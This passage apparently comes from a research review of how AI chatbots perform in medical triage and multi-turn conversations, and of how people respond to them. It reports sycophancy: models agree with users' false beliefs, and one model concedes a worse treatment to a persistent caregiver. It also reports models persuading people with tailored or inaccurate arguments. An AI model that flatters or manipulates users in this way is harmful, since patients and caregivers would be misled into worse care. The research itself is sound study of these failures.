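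In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how far these instructions caused the failures. They first wrote 17 cases and gave them to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy was 63.6% under the exam-like instructions and 70.1% when the models received ordinary patient messages and replied freely. In one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 of 25 attempts when choosing a letter and in all 25 when answering freely. Both Claude models were right every time in both formats.

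An early version of the paper contained only this experiment, and its title named the format, "not model capability", as the problem. The second experiment gave a different result. This time Fraile Navarro and colleagues used Ramaswamy's 60 cases and six models, and had a second doctor check that the patient-style rewrites kept every fact and the same sense of urgency.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right on all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
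|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the exam-like instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The models now did slightly worse with free text than with the exam-like format overall, and much worse on emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew their general claim that natural conversation improves the models' performance.

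The emergency figures come from only four of the 60 cases, the ones that were unambiguous emergencies. Two were asthma and two were diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Each case had 16 versions, and the original 51.6% means that ChatGPT Health under-triaged the case in 33 of 64 answers. It did so in 28 of the 32 asthma answers but only 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis answers, which is a much narrower failure than missing half of all emergencies.

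How bad the asthma answers were is also debatable. In the second experiment, every free-text answer counted as under-triage was classed as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, one step below going to the emergency department now. For the asthma patient with no test results, the models' typical advice was to be seen the same day, within hours, at urgent care or an emergency department. The doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers did not share the original study's view that only immediate emergency care was adequate.

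About 60% of all the free-text answers made the next step depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. For the ketoacidosis patient who reported only symptoms, the models advised checking blood sugar and ketones straight away, and going to the emergency department if they were high or if the patient couldn't check. The two AI judges that scored the free text had instructions to ignore such contingencies, so they often put this advice in the less urgent category. In a real conversation, the patient could reply and the model could revise its advice.

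The format doesn't explain everything, however. In all four formats, the models usually did not send asthma patients to the emergency department when the patients reported only symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region, and most of their work used only one of the 16 versions of each case. When they ran all 16 versions of the symptom-only emergencies, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 asthma versions and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis versions. Claude did particularly badly when someone in the case played down the symptoms. If this carries over to real use, a relative saying that it is probably nothing could be as harmful as leaving out a symptom.

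They also could not tell whether changing the format changed the advice or only how it was scored, because the models wrote a new answer each time. They want a test in which the model can ask questions and receive answers written in advance. That would show whether the model asks for the right facts, without relying on a simulated patient. It would not show what a person does with the advice. To find that out, John Mafi, a doctor at UCLA Health quoted by Advisory Board, wants a controlled trial before companies release such products.

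### When one message contains every fact

If missing facts are a large part of the problem, a chatbot should do much better when the first message leaves nothing out. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested this for mental health in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. They gave each chatbot a single message about each of 112 invented cases. All but one of the chatbots were released between March 2025 and March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the messages and was told to include every fact needed to judge the urgency. Their median length was 564 words.

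The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, and in all 23 they still advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The true rate could be from about 2% to 16%, because the misses were concentrated in certain cases and chatbots. The rate was 8.1% when measured against the ratings of 50 clinicians instead of the researchers' own labels.

The other 763 of the 786 wrong answers were too urgent. The chatbots were right on only 19.6% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week, which is worse than random guessing, and they overstated the urgency of more than half of the routine cases. Some of this may reflect uncertainty about the right answer, since two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

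Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to overstate urgency more, which led to more needless trips, as in the headache example. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that frequent false alarms may also erode users' trust, and people might then ignore the warnings that matter. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health assistant.

The format of the answer mattered less here than it did for asthma and ketoacidosis. The chatbots recognised 96.2% of emergencies when they gave a one-sentence recommendation and 94.4% when they wrote a letter. Format may have mattered less because the messages were complete, so the chatbots could give advice without waiting for a blood test or a reply.

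The result contrasts sharply with the 51.6% for ChatGPT Health, but the two tests differed in medical field, models and cases as well as in how much the first message contained. In a product comparison using Ramaswamy's cases, according to Weilnhammer and colleagues, the medical AI tool OpenEvidence under-triaged 25% of the emergencies described by symptoms alone and none of those that came with objective clinical data, which suggests that the information does matter. People at home often have no such data, and someone in a psychiatric crisis is unlikely to write 564 well-chosen words. Weilnhammer and colleagues did not test whether the chatbots would notice a missing fact or ask for it.

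## How the model's answers change over a conversation

Weilnhammer and colleagues put every fact into one message, and the chatbots they tested missed few emergencies. Most people give their facts over several turns and ask about other things along the way. Spreading the facts out changes a model's answers, usually for the worse, even when the model has received every fact by the end.

Part of the reason is how a chat works. To write each reply, the model rereads the whole transcript, including its own earlier replies. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, write the model's input at turn *k* as

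H*ₖ* = (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, u*ₖ*)

where each u is a message from the user and each a is a reply. Nothing leaves this list when it stops being true. Suppose the woman with the headache begins by saying that it is probably a migraine, and the chatbot responds with advice about migraines. When she mentions her stiff neck two turns later, the model reads that fact alongside her opinion and its own advice, and has to work out which of them still hold.

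### One task split over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on 600 tasks, including short programs, database queries and school maths problems. They split each task into pieces. One problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts one at a time. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and selected which piece to reveal next.

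Fifteen models from 2024 and early 2025 scored 39% lower on average when they received a task in pieces across several messages. Rewording explained little of the drop, because the models kept 95% of their original score when they received the same pieces as a list in one message.

Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times to separate lost ability from lost consistency. They defined aptitude as the score in a good run (the 90th percentile) and unreliability as the gap between a good run and a bad one (the 10th percentile). Splitting the task lowered aptitude by 16% but raised unreliability by 112%, and good and bad runs of the same task ended about 50 points apart. The models could usually still solve the task, but whether they did varied from run to run, so a patient who has the conversation only once may get a bad run.

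The models tended to propose a full answer too early, fill the gaps with guesses, and then build on that answer when the user supplied the missing facts. They also relied too much on the first and last turns, and their long replies introduced assumptions that the user had never made.

GPT-4o averaged 76.6% on four of the tasks when the simulated user restated every fact in a final message, and 90.9% when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. The 14-point difference therefore came from the earlier messages in the conversation.

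Few real users give exactly one fact per message, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also became unreliable when the task was split into only two pieces. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse because their simulated user always supplied every fact eventually, and many participants in the Oxford trial left facts out. But real users can also object when the model guesses wrong, while the simulated user mostly just supplied the next fact.

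*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models misunderstand what the user wants rather than lose ability. The small drop in aptitude is consistent with this. So is a result in *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026), where training brought small models back to 92–100% of their one-message scores.

### Rejected options that stay in the transcript

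People also change their minds, or suggest a change and then drop it. Chen and colleagues adapted 414 of Laban's tasks to test this on eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B (2024) to GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 (both 2026). In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, so the right answer is $300. Partway through, the user might ask why the number of bags is important, or suggest two bags and then accept or reject the change.

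| How the user gave the task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 91.7% |
| Spread over several turns | 55.4% |
| Spread out, with two neutral questions | 51.0% |
| Spread out, with a change proposed and accepted | 49.9% |
| Spread out, with a change proposed and rejected | 47.4% |

Spreading the task over several messages lowered accuracy by 36.3 points. The neutral questions, which didn't change the task, lowered it by another 4.4 points. A rejected suggestion reduced accuracy more than an accepted one, and even within a single message it lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 84.2%.

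The models often kept using an option after the user had rejected it. Chen and colleagues looked at tasks that ten models (the original eight and two more) got right in the plain multi-turn version but wrong when the user suggested a change and then rejected it. In 60% of these cases, the wrong reply contained the rejected content. In one problem, two people earn $0.80 and $0.50 per task and complete 20 tasks each. The user suggested $0.90 for the first person and then withdrew it, but GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90 and gave a difference in earnings of $8 instead of $6. The automatic check counted any mention of the rejected content, even in an explanation, so the rejected option may not have caused all of these errors.

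Repetition lowered accuracy further. In four of the models, accuracy fell by 20.8 points after four rounds of proposing and rejecting a change, compared with 8.1 points after four rounds of neutral questions. A patient who raises one possible diagnosis after another is doing something similar, but none of the tasks was medical. The user was again simulated, partly by a script and partly by a model (Qwen3.6-27B).

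GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4 Flash kept at least 85% accuracy on code in every multi-turn version. Because both teams drew on the same collection of tasks, it is possible to make a rough comparison with GPT-4.1, one of the best models in the 2025 study:

| Task | GPT-4.1 (2025), one message → several turns | GPT-5.6 Luna (2026), one message → several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 96.6% → 72.6% | 96.0% → 93.0% |
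| Maths | 91.7% → 70.7% | 95.2% → 76.7% |
| Database queries | 93.0% → 46.0% | 94.4% → 43.0% |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7% → 62.9% | 86.5% → 41.4% |

The drop has nearly disappeared for code, so conversation doesn't inevitably cause it. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on conversational coding may be responsible. The rest of the table shows no comparable improvement, but the comparison puts the newer model at a disadvantage because Laban and colleagues stopped as soon as any reply was correct, while Chen and colleagues scored only the last one. Five of the eight models also scored 42% or 43% on database queries despite differing a lot in strength, which suggests that the test itself may limit scores.

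Even on code, the improvement is uneven. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88% to 58% when the user added two neutral questions. In the code tasks, users proposed changing only a function's name, which is an easy change to follow.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found a similar pattern with simulated users who added facts, revised them and switched tasks. GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 80.5% on school maths but only from 86% to 80% on repairs to real software. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 98% to 82% on the maths and from 86% to 84% on the repairs. But GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to zero on the repairs because it used up its allowance of tool calls. Progress so far is limited to certain models and kinds of task, so good results in coding are weak evidence that a model will keep track of what a patient tells it.

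### Sticking to an answer or switching

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on medical questions in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The questions came from Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), the US medical licensing exam (MedQA) and difficult real cases in the *JAMA* family of journals. The researchers introduced the answer options one at a time instead of showing them all together.

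Take an invented question about the sudden headache. The right answer is bleeding around the brain, and the wrong options are migraine, tension headache, sinusitis and cluster headache. The question can test three things:

- **Positive conviction**, or keeping a right answer. The model first chooses between bleeding and migraine. If it chooses bleeding, the next message asks it to consider tension headache and either stick or switch. Sinusitis and cluster headache follow. The model succeeds only if it keeps bleeding through all four turns.
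- **Negative conviction**, or continuing to abstain. The researchers remove bleeding from the options and replace it with "none of the above". The model succeeds if it rejects all four wrong diagnoses in turn.
- **Flexibility**, or switching when it should. The model first chooses between "none of the above" and migraine. If it abstains, the next message offers either bleeding or another wrong diagnosis. An ideal model would always accept bleeding and never accept the wrong one.

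A model with a fixed ranking of the options would score the same whether it saw them together or one by one, because the option it ranks highest also beats each rival separately. A lower score in the conversation therefore means that the model's choices were inconsistent. These are the results for five of the larger models on the *JAMA* cases:

| Model | Right with all options together | Kept the right answer | Kept abstaining | Left abstention for a wrong option | Left abstention for the right option |
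|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 76.2% | 49.0% | 20.1% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 52.5% | 19.2% | 53.0% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 37.8% | 25.8% | 59.7% | 93.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.3% | 60.2% | 19.2% | 46.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60.7% | 12.8% | 12.8% | 47.2% | 47.2% |

Averaged across all 17 models, accuracy was 14 to 17 points lower in conversation, depending on the question set. GPT-5.2 lost at most 2.5 points on any set, so the average describes older and smaller models better than recent ones.

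Abstaining was harder, even for GPT-5.2. In about half of the *JAMA* cases where every option was wrong, it had accepted one by the end of the conversation. Guo and colleagues report that abstention on MedQA fell by 32.4 points in conversation, about twice the drop in accuracy. However, they measure that drop in abstention from the models' accuracy when the right answer was available, so it combines the effect of conversation with the difficulty of rejecting every option.

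The last two columns show the reverse calibration problem, in which the model has to judge when to follow the person. GPT-4o accepted nearly every right suggestion but also more than half of the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues call it "blind switching" when a model accepts both at nearly the same rate, as Qwen 3 32B did. On MedQA, five of the 17 models did this, while the other 12 accepted right suggestions at least 10 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

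Guo and colleagues attribute blind switching to a tendency to agree with the user. That explanation fits the Qwen 3 models poorly, because they switched half the time and a model that always agreed would switch nearly every time. The three larger Qwen 3 models also kept the right answer in about 6% of MedQA questions and 13% of *JAMA* cases, close to the 6.25% and 12.5% expected from tossing a coin over four and three turns respectively. The models may have been answering at random, perhaps because the test required an immediate answer without reasoning.

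This study used a fixed script for the user's messages, which prompted the model to consider another option. The script included no reason for the option and no claim that it was right, though real patients often give both.

### When the user asks for the worse option

In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) gave the simulated user a preference. Each user was a caregiver, either a parent, a pet owner or the adult child of an older patient. The team used clinical guidelines and professional reference material to build 450 cases, each with a recommended action and a worse alternative. GPT-5.6 Luna played the caregiver for up to five turns, and GPT-6 Luna judged the advice.

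In the neutral condition, the caregiver asked an open question and followed up without stating a preference. In other conditions, the caregiver asked for the worse action, asked for the recommended one, or took on one of five personas, such as a frightened person or one who stresses practical limits. Some caregivers combined a persona with a request for the worse action.

The study recorded a failure at the first reply that left the patient with a clinically inferior plan. The judge stopped at that reply, so a model that withdrew its bad advice one turn later still failed. The failure rate therefore cannot fall from turn to turn, so the neutral condition is essential as a baseline. The table gives the share of cases with a failure by turn five, counting only cases where the model's first neutral reply was appropriate.

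| Model | Neutral | Persona only | Asks for worse action | Persona and worse action | Asks for recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 6.0% | 33.9% | 38.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 6.3% | 32.7% | 35.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 20.2% | 44.4% | 51.2% | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 22.9% | 70.2% | 62.8% | 20.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 34.4% | 37.5% | 39.3% | 26.9% |
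| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 46.1% | 74.9% | 83.3% | 38.0% |

User requests for the worse action raised the failure rate by 10 to 51 percentage points over neutral follow-up, while a persona alone added at most 7. A single-turn test would have missed most of these failures. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 7.1% of cases in its first reply, 42.0% by turn two and 70.2% by turn five. Muse Spark 1.3 failed in 11.1% of cases involving older adults and 21.1% of those involving children, the only two groups the team tested it on, so a model can fail far less often than most do under such requests.

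In one conversation, a caregiver asked Claude Sonnet 5 for acid-suppressing medicine for a healthy four-month-old who often spat up. Claude advised against it because the medicine would not help and could raise the risk of infection. The caregiver mentioned no new symptoms, but repeated that medicine was the only manageable option and asked about a short, monitored trial. Claude restated its objections, but set out a two-week trial and offered to write the prescription if the caregiver still wanted it. Only the caregiver's persistence had changed since Claude's refusal. The judge counted this as a failure with moderate potential harm, though someone who values parental choice might judge it less severely.

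Each conversation developed differently, so Mishra and colleagues also gave every model the same transcripts, in which all the advice so far had been appropriate. In children's cases, GPT-5.6 Sol's next reply was inappropriate 4.1% of the time after a neutral conversation and 23.7% after one in which the caregiver wanted the worse action.

In 112 of the cases about older adults, the models failed about as often when the patient asked for the worse action (45.3%) as when the patient's adult child did (44.7%). An instruction to put the patient's care first reduced Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate in children's cases from 64.8% to 48.4%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's only from 37.3% to 34.5%.

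Human ratings support the direction of the effect more than its size. Two medical trainees read 30 neutral conversations and 30 in which the caregiver wanted the worse action. The researchers had picked neutral conversations in which the AI judge found no failures, but each trainee found eight. The gap in failure rate between the two conditions was 46.7 points according to the AI judge, but 20.0 and 16.7 points according to the trainees, and the margins of error for the trainees' figures reached or crossed zero. The simulated caregivers also kept repeating their request, and Mishra and colleagues do not estimate how often real caregivers would do so.

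### Why training on human approval may produce agreement

Models can be sycophantic even when the user doesn't persist. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), models from seven families agreed 63.7% of the time on average when users stated a wrong answer as their opinion.

The usual explanation for why chat models agree with users is how developers train them. People choose the better of two replies, many times over, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices. Training then steers the chat model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the chat model learns to agree.

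Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Suppose that, before this training, a share *p* of the model's replies agree with a user's false belief and the rest correct it. Let *w* be the average weight that training gives to agreeing replies, divided by the average weight it gives to corrections. In an idealised version of the training,

**share that agree afterwards = *pw* / (*pw* + 1 − *p*)**

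If *p* is 30% and *w* is 1.5, agreement rises to 39%. If *w* is below 1, agreement falls. If *p* is 1%, a *w* of 1.5 raises it to 1.5%, so a model that is already confident of the facts hardly changes. A reply's weight grows exponentially with its score from the reward model, so a few agreeing replies with very high scores can push *w* above 1 even when corrections score better on average.

Some evidence suggests that *w* exceeds 1 in practice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes earlier evidence as mostly observational. In its own computational experiments, reward models often favoured agreement, and this changed the chat models' behaviour in every set-up. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed human choices that Anthropic had collected for training. Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of whether people preferred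 it, although they also favoured truthful replies.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that, in three collections of human choices, the preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average, and ties were common. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Human approval therefore seems to encourage unwarranted agreement in some situations, but not flattery in general.

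OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026).

Seeking the user's approval can't explain every failure over several turns. It may explain why a model offered a prescription to a persistent caregiver, although Mishra and colleagues did not trace the failures they found to any particular cause. It doesn't explain well why GPT-5.6 Luna used a pay rate that the user had just withdrawn, since that reply went against what the user wanted. A model trained to disagree more readily could still fail to keep track of which facts apply.

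## How people change their minds during a conversation

Even if a model keeps track of every fact, the person using it still decides what to ask and what to believe. Three well-known biases affect those decisions. Suppose the woman with the sudden headache asks a chatbot what is wrong, and it replies that she probably has a migraine.

Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer or figure one meets. A woman whose chatbot first suggested a migraine is anchored if she then treats every new symptom as part of that migraine. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and favour, information that supports what one already believes. She might ask whether migraines can cause a stiff neck, and the chatbot can truthfully say yes, but she would learn more by asking what else could cause both a headache and a stiff neck. Automation bias means assuming that a machine's answer is right and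 giving too little weight to evidence against it. She shows this bias if her sister points out that the headache came on very fast for a migraine and she dismisses the point because she thinks the chatbot knows more about medicine.

These biases are hard for an observer to tell apart, because they all keep her believing she has a migraine. If she does have one, they do no harm and may even stop someone from talking her out of a correct belief. The harm depends on how often the model is wrong and whether people hold back from following its advice when it is.

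### Talking to a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues report two experiments that measured how people change their minds during a conversation with an AI model. In the first, 192 online workers each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each option, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 (the March 2023 version), and then gave new probabilities. They typically spent about seven minutes on each question. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's first answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

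Talking with the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by copying the model, which scored 75% on its own. They would also have scored 71% by taking the model's answer in a random 80% of cases and keeping their own in the rest.

However, participants' reliance on the model was calibrated, though only weakly. The average shift would take an undecided person to 82% confidence in the model's answer when it was right and 69% when it was wrong, so even wrong answers moved people a long way. When the model's first answer was wrong, participants ended up right in 72 of 192 cases (37.5%).

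Half of the participants also saw AI-written arguments for both options before they started talking, similar to a one-turn version of formal debate between AIs. Recchia and colleagues hoped that this would weaken confirmation bias by making people consider the other option. These participants moved towards the model's answer less than the others did. They were right more often only on the quarter of questions that the model got wrong, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the difference could be due to chance. The probabilities they gave were less accurate overall, probably because they were less confident in a model that was usually right.

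### Checking the answer online

People can also check a chatbot's answer elsewhere. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 similar questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave one probability before reading a fixed answer from GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), another after reading it, and a final one after about 20 minutes of online research without AI. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time.

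After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of its claims. The woman with the headache could look up migraine and read that it often makes people sensitive to light. This is true and fits her symptoms, but bleeding around the brain can also make people sensitive to light, so what she read should hardly change her mind.

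Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. A legal question that misleads GPT-4 could also mislead someone who reads about it online with no prior opinion. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and scored 73%, about the same as the 74% scored by people who saw GPT-4's answer before researching. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 main participants, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answer may have helped the weakest researchers and hurt the strongest, but ten people are too few to be sure.

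Half of the main participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. The list did not improve their accuracy, and experts thought that only about 40% of the questions would help a non-expert. A later group earned $15 for each right answer, but they too became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

### Whether more turns lead to worse answers

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who talked to a model scored higher than either the model alone or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data to see how this had happened. On factual exam questions, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, and those that ended in a wrong answer averaged 5.6. Each extra turn was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and with 15% lower odds in a replication.

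Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If one-turn conversations were right 75% of the time, six-turn conversations would be right about 68% of the time at the lower rate of decline and 57% at the higher one.

But this doesn't show that talking for longer made people worse, because they chose when to stop. Hard questions lead to both more turns and more errors. Suppose that people get 90% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones, however long they talk, and that they settle most of the easy ones in a single turn:

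| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 80 | 20 | 72 + 10 = 82% |
| Several turns | 20 | 80 | 18 + 40 = 58% |

Here the number of turns has no effect on anyone, yet short conversations appear 24 points better.

Two other results favour this kind of explanation. Bowman's participants also answered questions about long reading passages, and the number of turns had no detectable relation to their accuracy on those questions. In Recchia's first experiment, which used questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to, short conversations did not go with better answers either. Recchia and colleagues suspect that Bowman's participants answered the exam questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This would explain how they beat the model without being good at spotting its mistakes. Long conversations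 may still do some harm themselves, since models' answers often get worse as conversations get longer.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by assigning the number of turns at random. Researchers would record each person's answer before and after a conversation of one, three or six turns. Because of the random assignment, hard questions would be equally common at every length, so any difference in the gain and loss rates beyond chance would come from the length. The analysis would have to include people who quit early, because they may already have been sure of their answers.

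No published experiment seems to have varied the length of a conversation with an AI and scored people's answers as right or wrong. *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024) used a chatbot that either answered at once or held the conversation for three, five or seven turns, but it studied the quality of the conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) had people report their beliefs repeatedly while talking to GPT-5, but every conversation lasted four turns and concerned opinions with no right answer.

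*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) reports experimental evidence that the difficulty of earlier turns can affect a later choice. In the experiment, 1,648 people completed classic decision tasks through a scripted chatbot. The chatbot first asked some of them simple yes/no questions, such as whether they liked pop music. It asked others to compare four artists, giving figures for the first and describing the rest by reference to earlier ones. People in both groups favoured whichever option the chatbot presented as the current arrangement, and their choices changed with the wording. The harder conversation strengthened these biases in some tasks. A long and tiring consultation could therefore lead to a worse decision even if every reply were correct.

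### Live conversation compared with fixed text

Several experiments have randomly assigned people to either a live conversation or a fixed text. They test whether being able to reply matters, but not how many replies are best.

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models instructed to argue for a political position, with 76,977 UK adults. GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word message, a difference of about three points on a 100-point scale. GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further, a difference of about four points. However, the conversations lasted seven turns on average, so people also read much more in them. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, so the extra material may account for part of the difference. The instructions and training that made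 models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Conversation had a smaller advantage over a fixed message when the message responded to what the person believed. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked 903 American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. A conversation with GPT-5.2 about the theory lowered their belief by 14.6 points out of 100, a single tailored message lowered it by 11.8, and a chat about something unrelated lowered it by 1.4. The message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, but the true share could be anywhere from 58% to 101%, so the further turns may have added a lot or nothing. In a companion experiment with GPT-4, conversations normally lowered belief by 10.9 points, but by only 3.8 when the model was told not to use evidence or reasoning. Halving the length of its replies made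 no detectable difference. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from relevant evidence, which one good message can supply.

In both of these studies, the AI argued for one side and the researchers measured how much people changed their minds. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used science and logic questions with right answers, which makes it possible to separate gains in accuracy from losses. In one of its experiments, 420 students either discussed each question with an AI for up to five minutes or saw a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons. The researchers instructed the AI to argue for an assigned answer.

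The last question was always one that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Conversation more than doubled the share of students whom the AI persuaded to give up their correct answer, from 17% with a hint to 42%.

Conversation also helped more when the AI was right. The next table covers earlier questions on which the AI disagreed with students who did not learn the right answers afterwards.

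| | Gain rate when the AI was right | Loss rate when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |
| One-line hint | 25% | 32% |

Students followed a right hint no more often than a wrong one. In conversation, they could judge the AI's reasons, and they followed it much more often when it was right than when it was wrong. At these rates, conversation improves average accuracy if the AI is right in more than 37% of disagreements, while a hint does so only if the AI is right in more than 56%. An AI that is usually right would therefore help more people through conversation than through hints, but it would also talk more people out of right answers when it was wrong.

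The advantage of true arguments is less certain than it looks in the table. Each student's AI was either always right or always wrong on these questions, so the two columns describe different students. On the first question there was no detectable gap between the two groups (65% against 59%), although another experiment in the same paper found one (88% against 54%). The advantage also disappeared on questions where people had little confidence in their own answer. Conversation may help people tell true arguments from false ones mainly on subjects they already know something about. If so, it would help many patients less.

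*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that participants sometimes misidentified the position the AI had taken. In a conversation, people can at least ask the AI what it meant.

Chatbots can influence people even when instructed not to recommend anything. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. Before advising on one of these dilemmas, most participants discussed it with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, while a control group read a fixed AI-written text. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire about their values.

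Compared with a control group that read a fixed text, people who had talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal goals, especially their own success, and away from concern for others and for tradition. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 of the usual spread between people, depending on the chatbot. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, in a session that lasted about half an hour. The fixed text only restated considerations already in the dilemma, whereas the chatbots could raise others, so the shift may have come from what the chatbots said rather than from the chance to reply. The dilemmas had no right answer, so the shift made decisions neither better nor worse. But someone who accepts a job at the end of such a chat could be acting on priorities that would soon fade.

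It is unclear how far these effects extend beyond paid experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than human experts in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. The paper warns that it is hard to hold people's attention that long outside a paid survey, and that AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against someone the listener already trusts, such as their own doctor. But a person with a frightening symptom may willingly spend 14 minutes talking to an AI, and may have no doctor to ask that evening.

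### Arguments fitted to the person

A chatbot that remembers its user can change both how it speaks and which arguments it chooses. In the stock-ranking experiment from *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman and colleagues varied these separately. The AI matched its manner to some participants' personalities, fitted its arguments to other participants' circumstances and values, and did both or neither for the rest. The kind of personalisation did not change the recommended ranking or the evidence behind it.

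Tailoring the AI's arguments to each participant roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking, while adapting its manner to them had no reliable effect on their rankings. Participants noticed the personalisation and felt more influenced, but noticing it was not enough to protect them. Those who began furthest from the AI's ranking moved furthest towards it, even though they rated its advice as less correct. People with less investment expertise also seemed easier to influence, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

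Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Giving models information about each person added 0.43 points to their persuasive effect on average, and never more than one point. The difference may come partly from the measures, since a change in a ranking of three stocks is not comparable with points on an opinion scale. The subject could also matter, because a person's finances and attitude to risk affect which stock suits them more than they affect whether a policy is good.

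Fitting arguments to a person's circumstances is not necessarily manipulative, since good financial advisers and doctors do it too. But in the stock experiment, the researchers had assigned the AI's ranking without regard to the participant, so the fitted arguments made an arbitrary recommendation look as if it had been chosen for that person. A user would find this hard to detect in a single conversation.

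### Questions that catch errors

In 72 conversations, Recchia's participants reached the right answer even though the model had earlier got the question wrong. These conversations give some idea of how people catch mistakes. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 successes resulted from slips, prior knowledge, outside help or apparent luck. In the remaining 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer by probing the model in different ways, or did both.

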